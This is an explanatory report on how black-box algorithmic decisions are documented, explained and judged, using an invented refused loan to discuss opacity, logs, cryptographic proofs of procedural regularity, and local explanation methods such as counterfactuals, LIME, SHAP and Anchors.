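# Documenting, explaining and judging the outcomes of black-box algorithms

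## One refused loan and two different questions

A black-box algorithm is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but whose way of turning one into the other is secret or too complex to follow. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers use them to screen job applicants, and some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. An outcome is the system's output for one case, or the decision somebody makes based on it. People who receive a bad outcome usually want to know why it happened and whether it was right. These are separate questions, though much of the writing on the subject treats them as a single request for an "explanation". A small invented case shows the difference.

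A woman asks a bank for a loan. A computer model estimates the probability that she will repay at 0.64. The bank lends only to applicants above 0.70, so it refuses her. It keeps every record of the decision: her application, the model's inputs, the model version, the estimate and the threshold. She writes to ask why the bank refused her and whether the refusal was wrong.

The bank can rerun the calculation and get 0.64 each time, but it may still be unable to tell her what in her application led to 0.64 rather than 0.74. It also does not know whether she would have repaid, because it never lent her the money.

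### Where the two numbers come from

The bank wants to know whether the applicant will repay the loan. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe the general task as guessing an unknown quantity from things one can observe. The unknown quantity is the target, here whether she repays. The observable things are features, such as her income, her credit history and how much of her available credit she already uses. The model is the function that turns feature values into an output. A learning algorithm, not a person at the bank, produced this function by fitting it to past loans, for which the bank knew the borrower's features and whether the borrower had repaid.

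The output, 0.64, is her score. If the score is accurate, about 64 of every 100 applicants with the same feature values will repay and 36 will default. The score describes a group of people who look alike in the bank's data, while she herself will either repay or not. It is also only an estimate. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) stresses that a lender never sees the true probability of repayment. The lender has a model's approximation of that probability, applied to the feature values on file, which may contain mistakes.

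The threshold is the score above which the decision is favourable. Unlike the score, it does not estimate anything about the applicant. It follows from what the bank stands to gain and lose. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, use a toy lender that earns $300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $700 on a default. If *p* is the probability of repayment, such a lender breaks even when

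*p* × 300 = (1 − *p*) × 700,

which gives *p* = 0.70. At 0.64 the average loan brings in 0.64 × $300 and costs 0.36 × $700, a loss of $60. These figures would account for our bank's threshold exactly. If a default cost the bank only $300, the break-even point would drop to 0.50, and the same woman with the same score would get her loan.

Profit is only one of a lender's possible aims. Raising the threshold means refusing more people who would have repaid, and lowering it means lending to more who will default, so whoever sets it decides how many mistakes of each kind to accept. Freiesleben and colleagues call this choosing an "inductive risk" and treat it as an ethical choice that the lender has to make.

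Part of her first question is easy to answer. The bank refused her because her score was below 0.70, and somebody at the bank can say who chose that threshold and why. It is harder to explain why she scored 0.64.

### Three sources of opacity

The bank might fail to explain the 0.64 for several different reasons. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning: deliberate secrecy, the public's lack of technical training, and the complexity of the learned models themselves. Selbst and Barocas adapted the list for lawyers in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). The distinction matters in practice because disclosure, the remedy critics most often demand, does not work equally well on all three.

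Disclosure can solve the problem when a model is secret. The bank, or the company that sold it the model, knows how the model works and will not tell. Even a simple model can be kept secret. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of *decision trees*, which a person can read like a flow chart but a company can still keep as a trade secret. A well-known real case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not check the tool's method because it was proprietary. The court let judges go on using COMPAS, but only with written warnings about its limits and never as the deciding factor in a sentence. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that the obstacle was purely legal, since any reviewer with statistical training could have assessed the tool with access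 to it.

Companies may not agree to disclosure even if it would work. They cite trade secrecy, and they argue that applicants who know the rules will "game" them, for instance by changing the details the model uses without becoming more likely to repay. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that both worries are sometimes real, but add that a decision-maker with something to hide would raise them too, so regulators should not take them at face value.

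Lack of technical training is a different obstacle. If the bank gives the applicant the source code but she cannot program, she is hardly better off, and Selbst and Barocas note that even some training in programming may not be enough. Disclosure is necessary, but it helps her only if she acquires the training or finds somebody with it to read the material for her.

With complexity, disclosure of the model runs out. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are so numerous and interdependent that people cannot take them in even with everything in front of them. Their test is whether a person can work through the model mentally, from inputs to output. They name four mathematical properties that bear on this, and the loan model can illustrate each:

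- Linearity. An extra $1,000 of income changes the score by the same amount, whatever the applicant's income was to begin with.
- Monotonicity. Extra income always moves the score in the same direction.
- Continuity. A tiny change in income never makes the score jump.
- Dimensionality. This is the number of features in the model, and a person can keep track of only a few at once.

A model that is linear in three features is easy to follow. A learned model may have hundreds of features, and extra income may raise one applicant's score and lower another's, depending on their debts and how long they have held their jobs. The applicant, her lawyer and the bank's engineers could all study such a model in full and still be unable to usefully explain why it gave her 0.64.

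Scholars dispute how much of this opacity anyone has to accept. Cofone and Strandburg observe that the decision-maker chooses the model, and that a simpler one often performs nearly as well. They also think that a good deal about an inscrutable model is worth disclosing, such as its objectives and the data behind it. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, goes further and denies that any system is wholly inscrutable. Its builders had a purpose and some grounds for thinking the system fit for it, and they can state and test both. If they cannot, Kroll calls it malpractice. This is a strong argument about whether the bank should use the model at all, but it helps less with the applicant's own question, and Kroll doubts that explanations of individual outcomes are the right thing to ask for.

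### Documentation, explanation and justification

Three terms keep the applicant's questions apart from each other and from the bank's files.

*Documentation* is any record of how people designed a system, how they tested it or what it did. A system can have excellent documentation even if nobody understands it. The bank's file on the refusal is documentation, and so is a report on how well the model predicted repayment before the bank started using it.

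An *explanation* is an account of why the system produced this outcome rather than another. For the applicant, it would identify what in her file led the model, given what it had learned from earlier borrowers, to score her at 0.64 and not above 0.70. "Your score was too low" explains why a score of 0.64 led to a refusal, but not why she scored 0.64.

A *justification* gives reasons why the outcome is correct or acceptable, whatever produced it. An experienced loan officer who had never seen the model could read the woman's application and give sound reasons for refusing her. Those reasons might justify the refusal even if the model used none of them.

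Everyday speech and the law both tend to treat the last two as one. Ed Felten (2017), in *What does it mean to ask for an "explainable" algorithm?*, takes the example of a judge. A judge who is asked to explain a sentence will give legal grounds for it, which amount to a justification. A sore knee or bad weather may also have influenced the sentence, and the judge can sincerely leave that out. Felten thinks the two questions are easier to separate with an algorithm.

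He also imagines the opposite case, a credit model that takes account of the colour of people's socks. Suppose careful studies confirm that sock colour is correlated with default. The bank could then tell an applicant exactly why it turned her down. Many people would still find the decision unreasonable, and more detail about how the model uses sock colour would not change their minds.

Research on explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of such systems understandable, has its own reason for treating the two questions together. According to Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, most of this research values explanations as a means of finding out whether a decision is justified. An explanation may well help with that, but we can tell whether it has helped only if we know what would make a refusal justified or wrong.

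### Four senses of "wrong"

"Wrong" could mean at least four things in the applicant's letter. One of them refers to a specification, which is a statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. The bank's specification is to lend if the score is above 0.70 and otherwise refuse.

- Wrong by the specification: the system did not do what its stated rule required.
- Wrong by the facts: the outcome does not match what is true of the case, or turns out to be.
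- Wrong by the evidence: the outcome is not what correct and sufficient information about the case supported at the time.
- Wrong by the norm: the outcome fails the purpose, the law or the moral standard that the decision should serve.

Freiesleben and colleagues formally distinguish three decisions, any two of which can differ: the one that matches the truth about a borrower, the one that her real features warrant at the chosen threshold, and the one that the lender actually made.

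The refusal is correct according to the specification, because 0.64 is below 0.70. The other verdicts depend on details the example doesn't give, and different details would lead to different combinations of verdicts.

Suppose first that the bank's data about her are correct and sufficient and that the score is accurate. Then the evidence supported refusing her at the bank's threshold. Of every 100 applicants like her, 64 would have repaid, but the bank would lose $6,000 by lending to all 100 on the toy lender's terms. If it refuses them all, 64 of the refusals are mistakes about the applicant, even though the evidence and the bank's costs supported each one.

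Suppose instead that the bank's file contains a default by another woman with the same name, and that without it the score would have been 0.78. The refusal is still right by the specification, because the software applied its rule correctly to the number it had. But it is wrong by the evidence, because correct information supported a loan. Suppose also that she loses her job a month later, which nobody could have foreseen, and that she would have defaulted. The refusal then turns out, by luck, to be right by the facts.

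In another version, the file is accurate and she would have defaulted, but her score fell below 0.70 because she lives in a neighbourhood where many borrowers have defaulted. She can hardly complain about the rule, the prediction or the data. She can still object that a bank should not hold her neighbours' debts against her, and if the law or a sound principle of fairness supports her objection, the refusal is wrong by the norm.

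Judging the decision by the specification can also give a different answer from judging it by the other standards. If the model had given her 0.74 and a programming error had still led to a refusal, the refusal would have been wrong by the specification, even if she later defaulted on every debt she had.

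## What documentation records and what it can prove

The bank has kept every record of its decision, but different records prove different things. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) separates records *about* a system, which cover how people commissioned, built and monitored it, from records *from* the system, which show how it ran. This report splits records about a system into design records, such as a plan for a model, and behaviour records, such as a measurement of it, because plans and measurements are evidence of different things. It calls records from the system event records.

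### Design records

Design records describe what the builders wanted from a system, what they made it from and what they decided along the way. Two formats are well known. A *datasheet*, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, describes who collected a dataset, how, and what it is suitable for. A *model card*, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describes a trained model and its intended use, usually with some test results.

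The EU's AI Act requires this kind of technical file for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring systems. According to Chappidi and colleagues, the file must cover the system's development, capabilities and limitations, including how its makers checked the models and datasets for bias and errors.

The applicant could learn from such records that the model predicts repayment, which past loans the bank trained it on, and that a credit committee set the threshold at 0.70. She might also find grounds for complaint. If she is self-employed and the datasheet shows that hardly any of the past borrowers were, the model had few similar cases to learn from, and her score of 0.64 deserves less trust than usual. But she could not tell whether a better-informed score would have been higher or lower. The datasheet is also the same for every applicant, including those who got their loans.

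### Behaviour records

Behaviour records are measurements of what a system does over many cases. They include tests before release, audits and error rates.

Say the bank tested its rule on 1,000 loans it had made before adopting the present threshold. The rule would have been wrong on 80 of them, an error rate of 8%. In each case, it would have either refused a borrower who repaid or accepted one who defaulted.

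The 8% is an average over everyone in the test, so it may not be the error rate for people with the applicant's score. Most of those tested may have had scores close to 1, where the model is seldom wrong. Suppose 25 of the 1,000 scored about 0.64. If the scores are accurate, 16 of those 25 repaid, and the rule would have refused all 25. The rule is therefore wrong for about 64% of people with her score, compared with 8% overall. The bank could also publish this figure, which would be more useful to her, but she still could not tell whether she belongs with the 16 who repaid or the 9 who did not.

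An audit tests a system by feeding it chosen inputs and comparing the outputs. An auditor might send the bank pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out two limits of this method. The auditor learns little about untested inputs, even ones very close to those in the test. And an auditor who sees only outputs cannot tell why two inputs produced different outputs. The program may contain a special rule for one of them, the two may fall into different categories, or the decision rule may be very sensitive to small changes.

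Records of a model's behaviour are better for revealing possible problems. Cofone and Strandburg want regulators to examine error rates and how errors and decisions are distributed across social groups, since a lender can disclose these figures without revealing trade secrets or helping anyone game the model. If the distribution were lopsided, the lender would have to justify it or disclose more. An applicant might eventually benefit, but only if there is something wrong with the decisions taken together.

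### Event records and replay

An event record, or log, covers a single run of the system, such as the one that led to the applicant's refusal. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically. According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), the aim is to let regulators check whether a system operated in line with its intended purpose and legal obligations.

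Kroll and colleagues note that a program logs only what its programmers set it to record, and that people can rewrite a log like any other file. Organisations therefore tend to restrict access to sensitive logs or send them to a separate machine.

If the log is complete, the bank can *replay* the decision by running the same model on the same inputs. If the system makes random choices, a second run may turn out differently unless the bank derives all the random numbers from one recorded starting number, the *seed*. If the model goes on learning after every decision, the version used to refuse her may no longer exist by the time she complains, so the bank would have to save each version. Writing alone a year later, Kroll argued that engineers can make any system reproducible, and that failing to do so where it matters is malpractice.

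Standard tools do not always keep the information needed for a faithful replay. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software and run AI models, looking for a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from content that changes whenever the content does. No platform by default recorded a fingerprint of everything that shapes an AI system's behaviour, meaning the model version together with its instructions, tools and settings. Of the 27 platforms for running models and agents, 16 gave each setup a version number by default, but a version number can stay the same when the setup changes. In one release process that Azarang examined, the identity field was blank in all fourteen records, and the only identifier that survived was the same for two different releases.

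Azarang adds that ordinary software fingerprints are enough when the model and its settings are fixed. They are probably enough for a bank with one frozen loan model, but probably not for a bank where a language model reads the applications and staff can edit its instructions at any time.

Some researchers ask for more than a log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* defines *traceability* as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour, and who was responsible for them. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) also requires a link to the purpose the system was created for. A traceable file would link the decision to refuse the woman to the model version, the loans it was trained on and the committee that chose the 0.70 threshold.

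The record should also cover data that passes between the bank and other organisations. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes work by Singh, Cobbe and Norval on "decision provenance", which follows data from one organisation to the next. If the applicant's file contains a default by another woman with the same name, studying the model would not reveal the mistake, but such a record could lead to the credit bureau that supplied it.

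### Proving that the bank followed its rule

So far the applicant has to take the bank's file on trust. She may suspect that an employee refused her on a whim and wrote the log entry afterwards. The bank does not want to publish its model, and it cannot publish other customers' data to show that it treated them the same way. Kroll and colleagues describe two cryptographic tools that can show whether her suspicion is right without publishing either.

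A *cryptographic commitment* is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The bank uses a secret *opening key* to compute a short string from a file, such as its model and threshold. It publishes the string and keeps the file and key private. Nobody can work out the file from the string. In practice, the bank also cannot find a different file and key that fit the same string, so it cannot swap the file later. When the bank reveals the file and key, anyone can check that they match the string.

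A commitment is not enough by itself, because the bank might have committed to gibberish or might refuse to reveal what it committed to. The scheme also needs a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A simple example shows how this is possible. A man wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling her which is which. She holds one in each hand, puts them behind her back, swaps them or leaves them, and shows them again. He tells her whether she swapped them. They do this twenty times. If the balls were identical, he would have to guess, and would be right all twenty times about once in a million attempts. After twenty correct answers, she can be confident that the colours differ, but she has learned nothing else about them.

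Cryptographers can construct proofs of this kind about what a computer program does. The bank would use them as follows:

1. Before it takes any applications, the bank computes a commitment *A* to its decision rule, which consists of the model and the threshold. It publishes *A* somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
2. When the woman applies, the bank computes a commitment *B* to the inputs it uses for her.
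3. When it refuses her, it computes a commitment *C* to that outcome.
4. It gives her *B*, *C* and a zero-knowledge proof that the three commitments fit together. The statement it proves is that it knows a rule *P*, inputs *x* and an outcome *y* such that *A* is a commitment to *P*, *B* to *x* and *C* to *y*, and *P*(*x*) = *y*.
5. She, or an expert acting for her, runs a program that checks the proof. Neither of them sees the model.
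6. If she goes to court, the judge can order the bank to open the commitments and can check the contents against what it published.

She now knows that the rule was in place before the bank had heard of her, and that applying it to the inputs in *B* led to the refusal. If the bank uses the same *A* for all its customers, they know that the same rule decided all their cases. Kroll and colleagues use the term *procedural regularity* for this, meaning that the decision-maker announces a set of rules and applies them consistently. The bank can also prove some facts about the rule, for instance that her score would have been the same if she were a man.

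None of this shows that the bank was right to refuse her. The equation *P*(*x*) = *y* can hold for any rule and any inputs. The bank could commit to a rule that refuses everyone whose surname begins with M, apply it faithfully and give each rejected customer a valid proof. If *x* included the other woman's default, the proof would show that the bank had correctly applied its rule to false information, and the applicant could discover the mistake only if the bank opened *B* for her. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that regular procedure does not guarantee good policy, and that showing a procedure to be well justified is a separate task.

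The limit matters much less in Kroll and colleagues' main example, the lottery through which the United States offers 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspected that officials were choosing the winners, and in the 2012 lottery programming errors led to incorrect results. Nobody could rerun the draw to check it, because the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system. They propose that the State Department publish commitments to its software and to the applications, use a seed that no interested party controls, and prove that the software, applications and seed together produce the announced results. A loser who sees that proof has little left to complain about, because the only correct winners of a lottery are those a fair draw picks. A loan applicant can reasonably ask for more: that the bank's rule be good and that its information about her be true.

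### How complete published records are

Few outsiders see a file as complete as this bank's. The best measurements of published documentation cover companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of these companies on how much they disclose about building, testing and distributing their main models. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

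The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Some of the drop since then may come from changes to the index, which revised its indicators and added new companies in 2025. But most companies it had scored before also did worse, with Meta down 29 points and Mistral down 37, and some stopped disclosing things they had disclosed earlier.

The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models and what effects the models have. Test results were easier to find but often lacked the detail outsiders would need to reproduce them. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. This is a serious gap in a record of a model's behaviour, because a model that has already seen the test questions will seem more capable than it is.

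The index covers what companies publish, and they may keep much better records internally. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found that record-keeping was widespread but that some employees resisted it.

### Why complete records may settle neither question

Better documentation would close many of these gaps. Suppose, then, that the bank has recorded everything and shows it all to the applicant. There is still an argument that she may get no answer to either of her questions:

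1. Her log entry shows that these inputs gave a score of 0.64 and a refusal.
2. A replay gives 0.64 again. This confirms the log entry without accounting for it.
3. The design records and the error rates are the same for every applicant, so they cannot by themselves account for the difference between her and somebody who got a loan.
4. An error rate of 8% does not identify which cases make up the 8%. Nobody can infer from it that her refusal was a mistake, or that it was not.
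5. To explain the refusal, somebody has to say what in her file made the difference. To condemn it, somebody has to show that it fails some standard.

The bank can therefore have complete records without having an explanation or a verdict.

The conclusion holds only where the model is too complex to follow and the file contains no visible fault. If the model adds up points for three features, the log and the model together explain the outcome, because anyone can see which feature lost her points. Some records are also enough on their own to show that an outcome was wrong. A log entry with a score of 0.74 and a refusal, for example, proves that the system broke its own rule.

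Someone might object to the second premise because a log can include much more than inputs and outputs. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka propose an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, that would continuously store a robot's sensor readings and data about its internal state. *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) argued that such a recorder would be critical to discovering why and how a robot caused an accident. A year later, *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence systems* claimed more cautiously that the recorder would "greatly facilitate (although not guarantee)" finding out why a robot or an AI made a particular decision. Winfield and Jirotka thought it more or less impossible to understand a neural network's decision by examining its internal structure.

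*The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* describes the same difficulty for an engineer who wants to know why a chatbot gave one wrong answer. The engineer can inspect the code, the weights and the calculations, and still be unable to interpret billions of arithmetical steps. A longer log would give the engineer more numbers to interpret. Researchers have since made some progress in interpreting such networks by analysing and experimenting on them, which goes well beyond keeping records.

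Even with a good recorder, investigators need other evidence. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock accident staged with a volunteer wearing a robotic exoskeleton. Other volunteers, playing the investigators, interviewed the wearer and the witnesses and considered their testimony alongside the recorder's data to work out what had happened and why.

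### Kroll's case against inscrutability

Kroll would say that this argument looks for understanding in the wrong place. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* treats the idea of a purely opaque computer system as a category error, because critics blame the machine for something its builders and operators chose.

On this view, people can understand any system in two ways. *Intensional* understanding comes from its design: what it is for, how it works towards that purpose, and why its designers chose this approach over others. *Extensional* understanding comes from its inputs, its outputs and its effects in the world. (The terms come from logic, where one can define a collection by a rule for membership or by listing its members.) The bank can have both kinds. If outsiders have neither, Kroll attributes this to the bank's power over them. Complexity does not excuse it, because aircraft systems are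 also complex and still come with robust safety guarantees.

Kroll also argues against demanding an explanation of each outcome. Such explanations tend to describe a mechanism without its context, and they may be "just-so" stories that make a bad model seem credible. A wrong output can also come with a plausible explanation, and people tend to believe machines. An explanation of one applicant's case does not reveal problems that show up only across many cases, such as discrimination. A credit model might learn, for example, that well-dressed people have higher incomes and so are better risks. Kroll would reject that model during validation, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. Policy should therefore require organisations to state their assumptions, their choices and their reasons for thinking the system is adequate.

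This is a good answer to a bank that claims it can't explain its algorithm. The bank has to be able to say why it predicts repayment from these features, which alternatives it rejected and how it checked the result. One of the questions Kroll wants reviewers to ask is whether only some of the designs under consideration would have produced a bad outcome, or all of them. This could help the applicant directly, because if the bank had rejected a design that would have approved her, she could demand to know why.

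It is a weaker answer to the question she asked. Suppose her neighbour applies on the same day, scores 0.74 and gets the loan. Intensional understanding does not distinguish the two cases, because the bank's purpose, assumptions and test results are the same for both women. Extensional understanding distinguishes them only by the fact that different inputs led to different outputs, which she already knew from the log. The two files may differ in fifty ways, and she still does not know which differences account for the gap between 0.64 and 0.74.

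Kroll could reply that she does not need to know this if the bank has validated its model properly. That might satisfy a regulator, but she has less reason to be satisfied, because Kroll concedes that even well-designed systems sometimes make mistakes, and she wants to know whether this one made a mistake in her case. Kroll also grants that explaining single outcomes and understanding the design can support each other, and that it is sometimes enough to describe how a system computed a particular output.

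## What it takes to explain a single outcome

The bank's records do not show why the applicant scored 0.64 when her neighbour scored 0.74. Researchers have developed several methods for finding out, each suited to a slightly different question, so the choice of method depends on exactly what the applicant wants to know.

### Why refused and not approved?

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller reviews what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things to each other. One lesson is that "why" questions are contrastive. Someone who asks why P happened usually wants to know why P happened instead of Q, which she expected. The philosopher Peter Lipton held that a good answer names a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q, and *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) applies his account to AI. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that one can answer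 a contrastive question completely without knowing every cause of the event, so the applicant does not need a full account of what produced her 0.64.

The right explanation of an outcome depends on which alternative the outcome is compared with. Miller describes a toy classifier of insects and spiders, in which bees and flies have five eyes and beetles have two. The number of eyes helps explain why the classifier labelled a picture a bee rather than a beetle, but not why it chose bee rather than fly. Similarly, if a loan applicant and her neighbour earn the same, income cannot explain why the bank refused her and accepted her neighbour, even though a higher income might have got her the loan.

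Some philosophers think the contrast adds little. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks traditional theories can deal with those that are. This dispute does not affect the applicant's case, because she plainly has an alternative in mind.

Even so, the bank could offer her any of three things under the name of an explanation:

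- The cause of the output: what in her file, run through this model, produced 0.64.
- A description of the model near her case: how the score changes when somebody varies her details a little.
- An account she can understand: a few reasons, selected from many and put in terms she knows.

The full calculation accurately describes the cause, but the applicant could not follow it. A simpler explanation, such as "Your income was too low", may be false. Researchers use the word *fidelity* for how closely an explanation matches what the model computes.

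The four methods below are all *local*, meaning they concern one case, and *post-hoc*, meaning analysts apply them to a finished model. Suppose the applicant's file shows that she earns $30,000 and uses 80% of her available credit.

### Counterfactuals

The bank could tell her that she would have been approved with a recorded income of $34,000 instead of $30,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explanations of this kind in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Each explanation gives the values of certain variables that led to the score, and other values that would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed the same. If *c*(*x*) is the decision on file *x*, the bank ideally looks for the smallest change *v* that would alter the decision, so that *c*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *c*(*x*).

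The bank can find the figure by rerunning the model with higher incomes. If each extra $1,000 of income adds 0.016 to her score, she would score 0.688 at $33,000 and 0.704 at $34,000, which is above the threshold. Nobody has to understand or reveal the model's inner workings. Wachter and colleagues hope such statements will help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

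However, there are usually many counterfactuals. If each percentage point cut from her credit use adds 0.004, she could also reach 0.704 by reducing it from 80% to 64%. To decide which change is smaller, the bank needs a way to compare dollars with percentage points. Wachter and colleagues don't specify one, and suggest giving people several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what those people can realistically change.

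The statement describes only what happens if someone changes her recorded income to 34,000 and leaves the other fields alone. If she earned the extra money by changing jobs, her time in her current job would drop to zero, which might lower her score. The bank also has not told her why the model gives income so much weight.

She also cannot assume that $35,000 would do as well as $34,000. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) distinguishes *strong* counterfactuals, which are the nearest files with a different decision, from *weak* ones, which can be any file with a different decision. A strong counterfactual would show her that every smaller change would fail. In practice the software searches for a nearby file without any guarantee that it has found the nearest, so she gets a weak one, which shows only the decision for that one file.

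### LIME

A complicated model may behave simply in a small area, much as a curved road looks straight over a few metres. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea in a method called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. For the loan it would work as follows:

1. The software makes up several thousand applications by varying the applicant's.
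2. It runs the bank's model on each of them and records the scores.
3. It gives more weight to the made-up applications that are closest to hers.
4. It fits a linear model with only a few features to these weighted scores.
5. The analyst reads off the weights of the linear model as the explanation.

If *f* is the bank's model, *g* the simple one and *π*(*z*) the closeness of a made-up application *z* to hers, then LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

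Σ *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*),

where the sum runs over the made-up applications and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. For the applicant, the weights might be +0.016 per $1,000 of income and −0.004 per percentage point of credit use.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed how useful explaining a single prediction can be, using a model that sorted internet posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The model classified 94% of unseen posts correctly, but LIME, their explanation method, showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class, so the high accuracy came from a quirk of the dataset.

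LIME does not show how far from the applicant's file its weights hold, so she cannot tell whether they still apply at an income of $40,000. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) acknowledges that this may mislead people. If the model bends sharply even close to her file, no straight line will match it. The software can measure the mismatch, and the bank should report it along with the weights.

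LIME also generates the made-up applications at random. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the sampling introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### Shapley values

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In their version, SHAP, the players are the features and the winnings are the difference between the average score and the applicant's score.

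Suppose for the moment that the model uses only income and credit use, and that it gives these averages:

| What the model uses from her file | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 |
| Her income only | 0.70 |
| Her credit use only | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.64 |

When a feature is missing, the software fills it in with other applicants' values and averages the results. If the analyst adds her income first, the score falls by 0.06, from 0.76 to 0.70, and adding her credit use then lowers it by another 0.06. If the analyst adds credit use first, it accounts for a fall of 0.04, and income for a fall of 0.08. The order makes a difference because the two features interact. A Shapley value is the average over all orders:

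- income: (−0.06 − 0.08) / 2 = −0.07
- credit use: (−0.06 − 0.04) / 2 = −0.05

Together they make −0.12, which is exactly the difference between 0.76 and 0.64. With any number of features, the value for feature *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

Here *n* is the number of features, *S* runs over every set of features that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the average score when the model uses only the features in *S* from her file. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

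Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way to divide the score that satisfies three conditions. The shares must add up to the score, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

The answer still depends on the comparison group. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between her value and the average. If the average applicant also earns $30,000, her income gets a value of zero, even though earning $4,000 more would have got her the loan. Both results are correct because SHAP compares her with the average applicant, while the counterfactual compares her with a version of herself that the bank would have approved.

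Filling in missing features can also create applicants who could not exist. For example, the software may combine one applicant's income with somebody else's enormous mortgage and run the model on the result. A dishonest lender can exploit this by building a model that discriminates on real applications but not on unrealistic ones. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) recounts how earlier researchers showed that this method can hide a biased model behind innocent-looking LIME and SHAP explanations.

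### Anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues designed *Anchors* in the same year as LIME to make clear which cases an explanation covers. An anchor is a rule whose conditions, when met, keep the decision the same. For the applicant, the rule might be that the model almost always refuses when income is below $31,000 and credit use is above 75%, whatever else is in the file.

Two numbers describe a rule of this kind. Its *precision* is the share of applications satisfying the rule that get the same decision as hers. If *A* is the rule, the analyst requires that

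P(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z* satisfies *A*) ≥ 1 − *ε*,

and Ribeiro and colleagues usually set *ε* at 0.05, for a precision of about 95%. Its *coverage* is the share of all applications that satisfy it. The software adds one condition at a time until the precision is high enough, because a rule with fewer conditions is easier to understand and covers more people.

One of their examples was a system that answers questions about pictures. For one picture, they found that the system answered "banana" to about 95% of questions containing the word "What", including "What is the ground made of?" This rule exposes the system's flaw more clearly than a list of weights would have.

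An anchor gives conditions that are enough for a refusal. It does not show the applicant how to get approved, since an application that doesn't meet those conditions may still be refused for another reason. Anchors also work less well near the threshold, and her 0.64 is not far from the threshold of 0.70. *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023) notes that rules near the threshold can become very complicated or cover very few cases.

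Two anchors can even cover the same person and give opposite decisions, because each rule allows exceptions. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reran the original experiments on three datasets, one of them about loans, and found such conflicts in all three.

### When explanations disagree

A bank that uses several methods to explain the same decision may get conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen them disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

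Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods tended to reverse each other's ranking of the features for at least some defendants. On images, however, LIME and SHAP ranked the regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or amounted to "don't know".

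Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods answer different questions, as with the income that had a Shapley value of zero. Disagreement is harder to justify when one method gives different answers to the same question. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports two runs of SHAP on the same model and the same refused loan applicant. The first run gave the size of the loan, existing credit lines and the loan's duration as the top three reasons. The second gave none of these, listing instead savings, the state of the applicant's current account and credit history.

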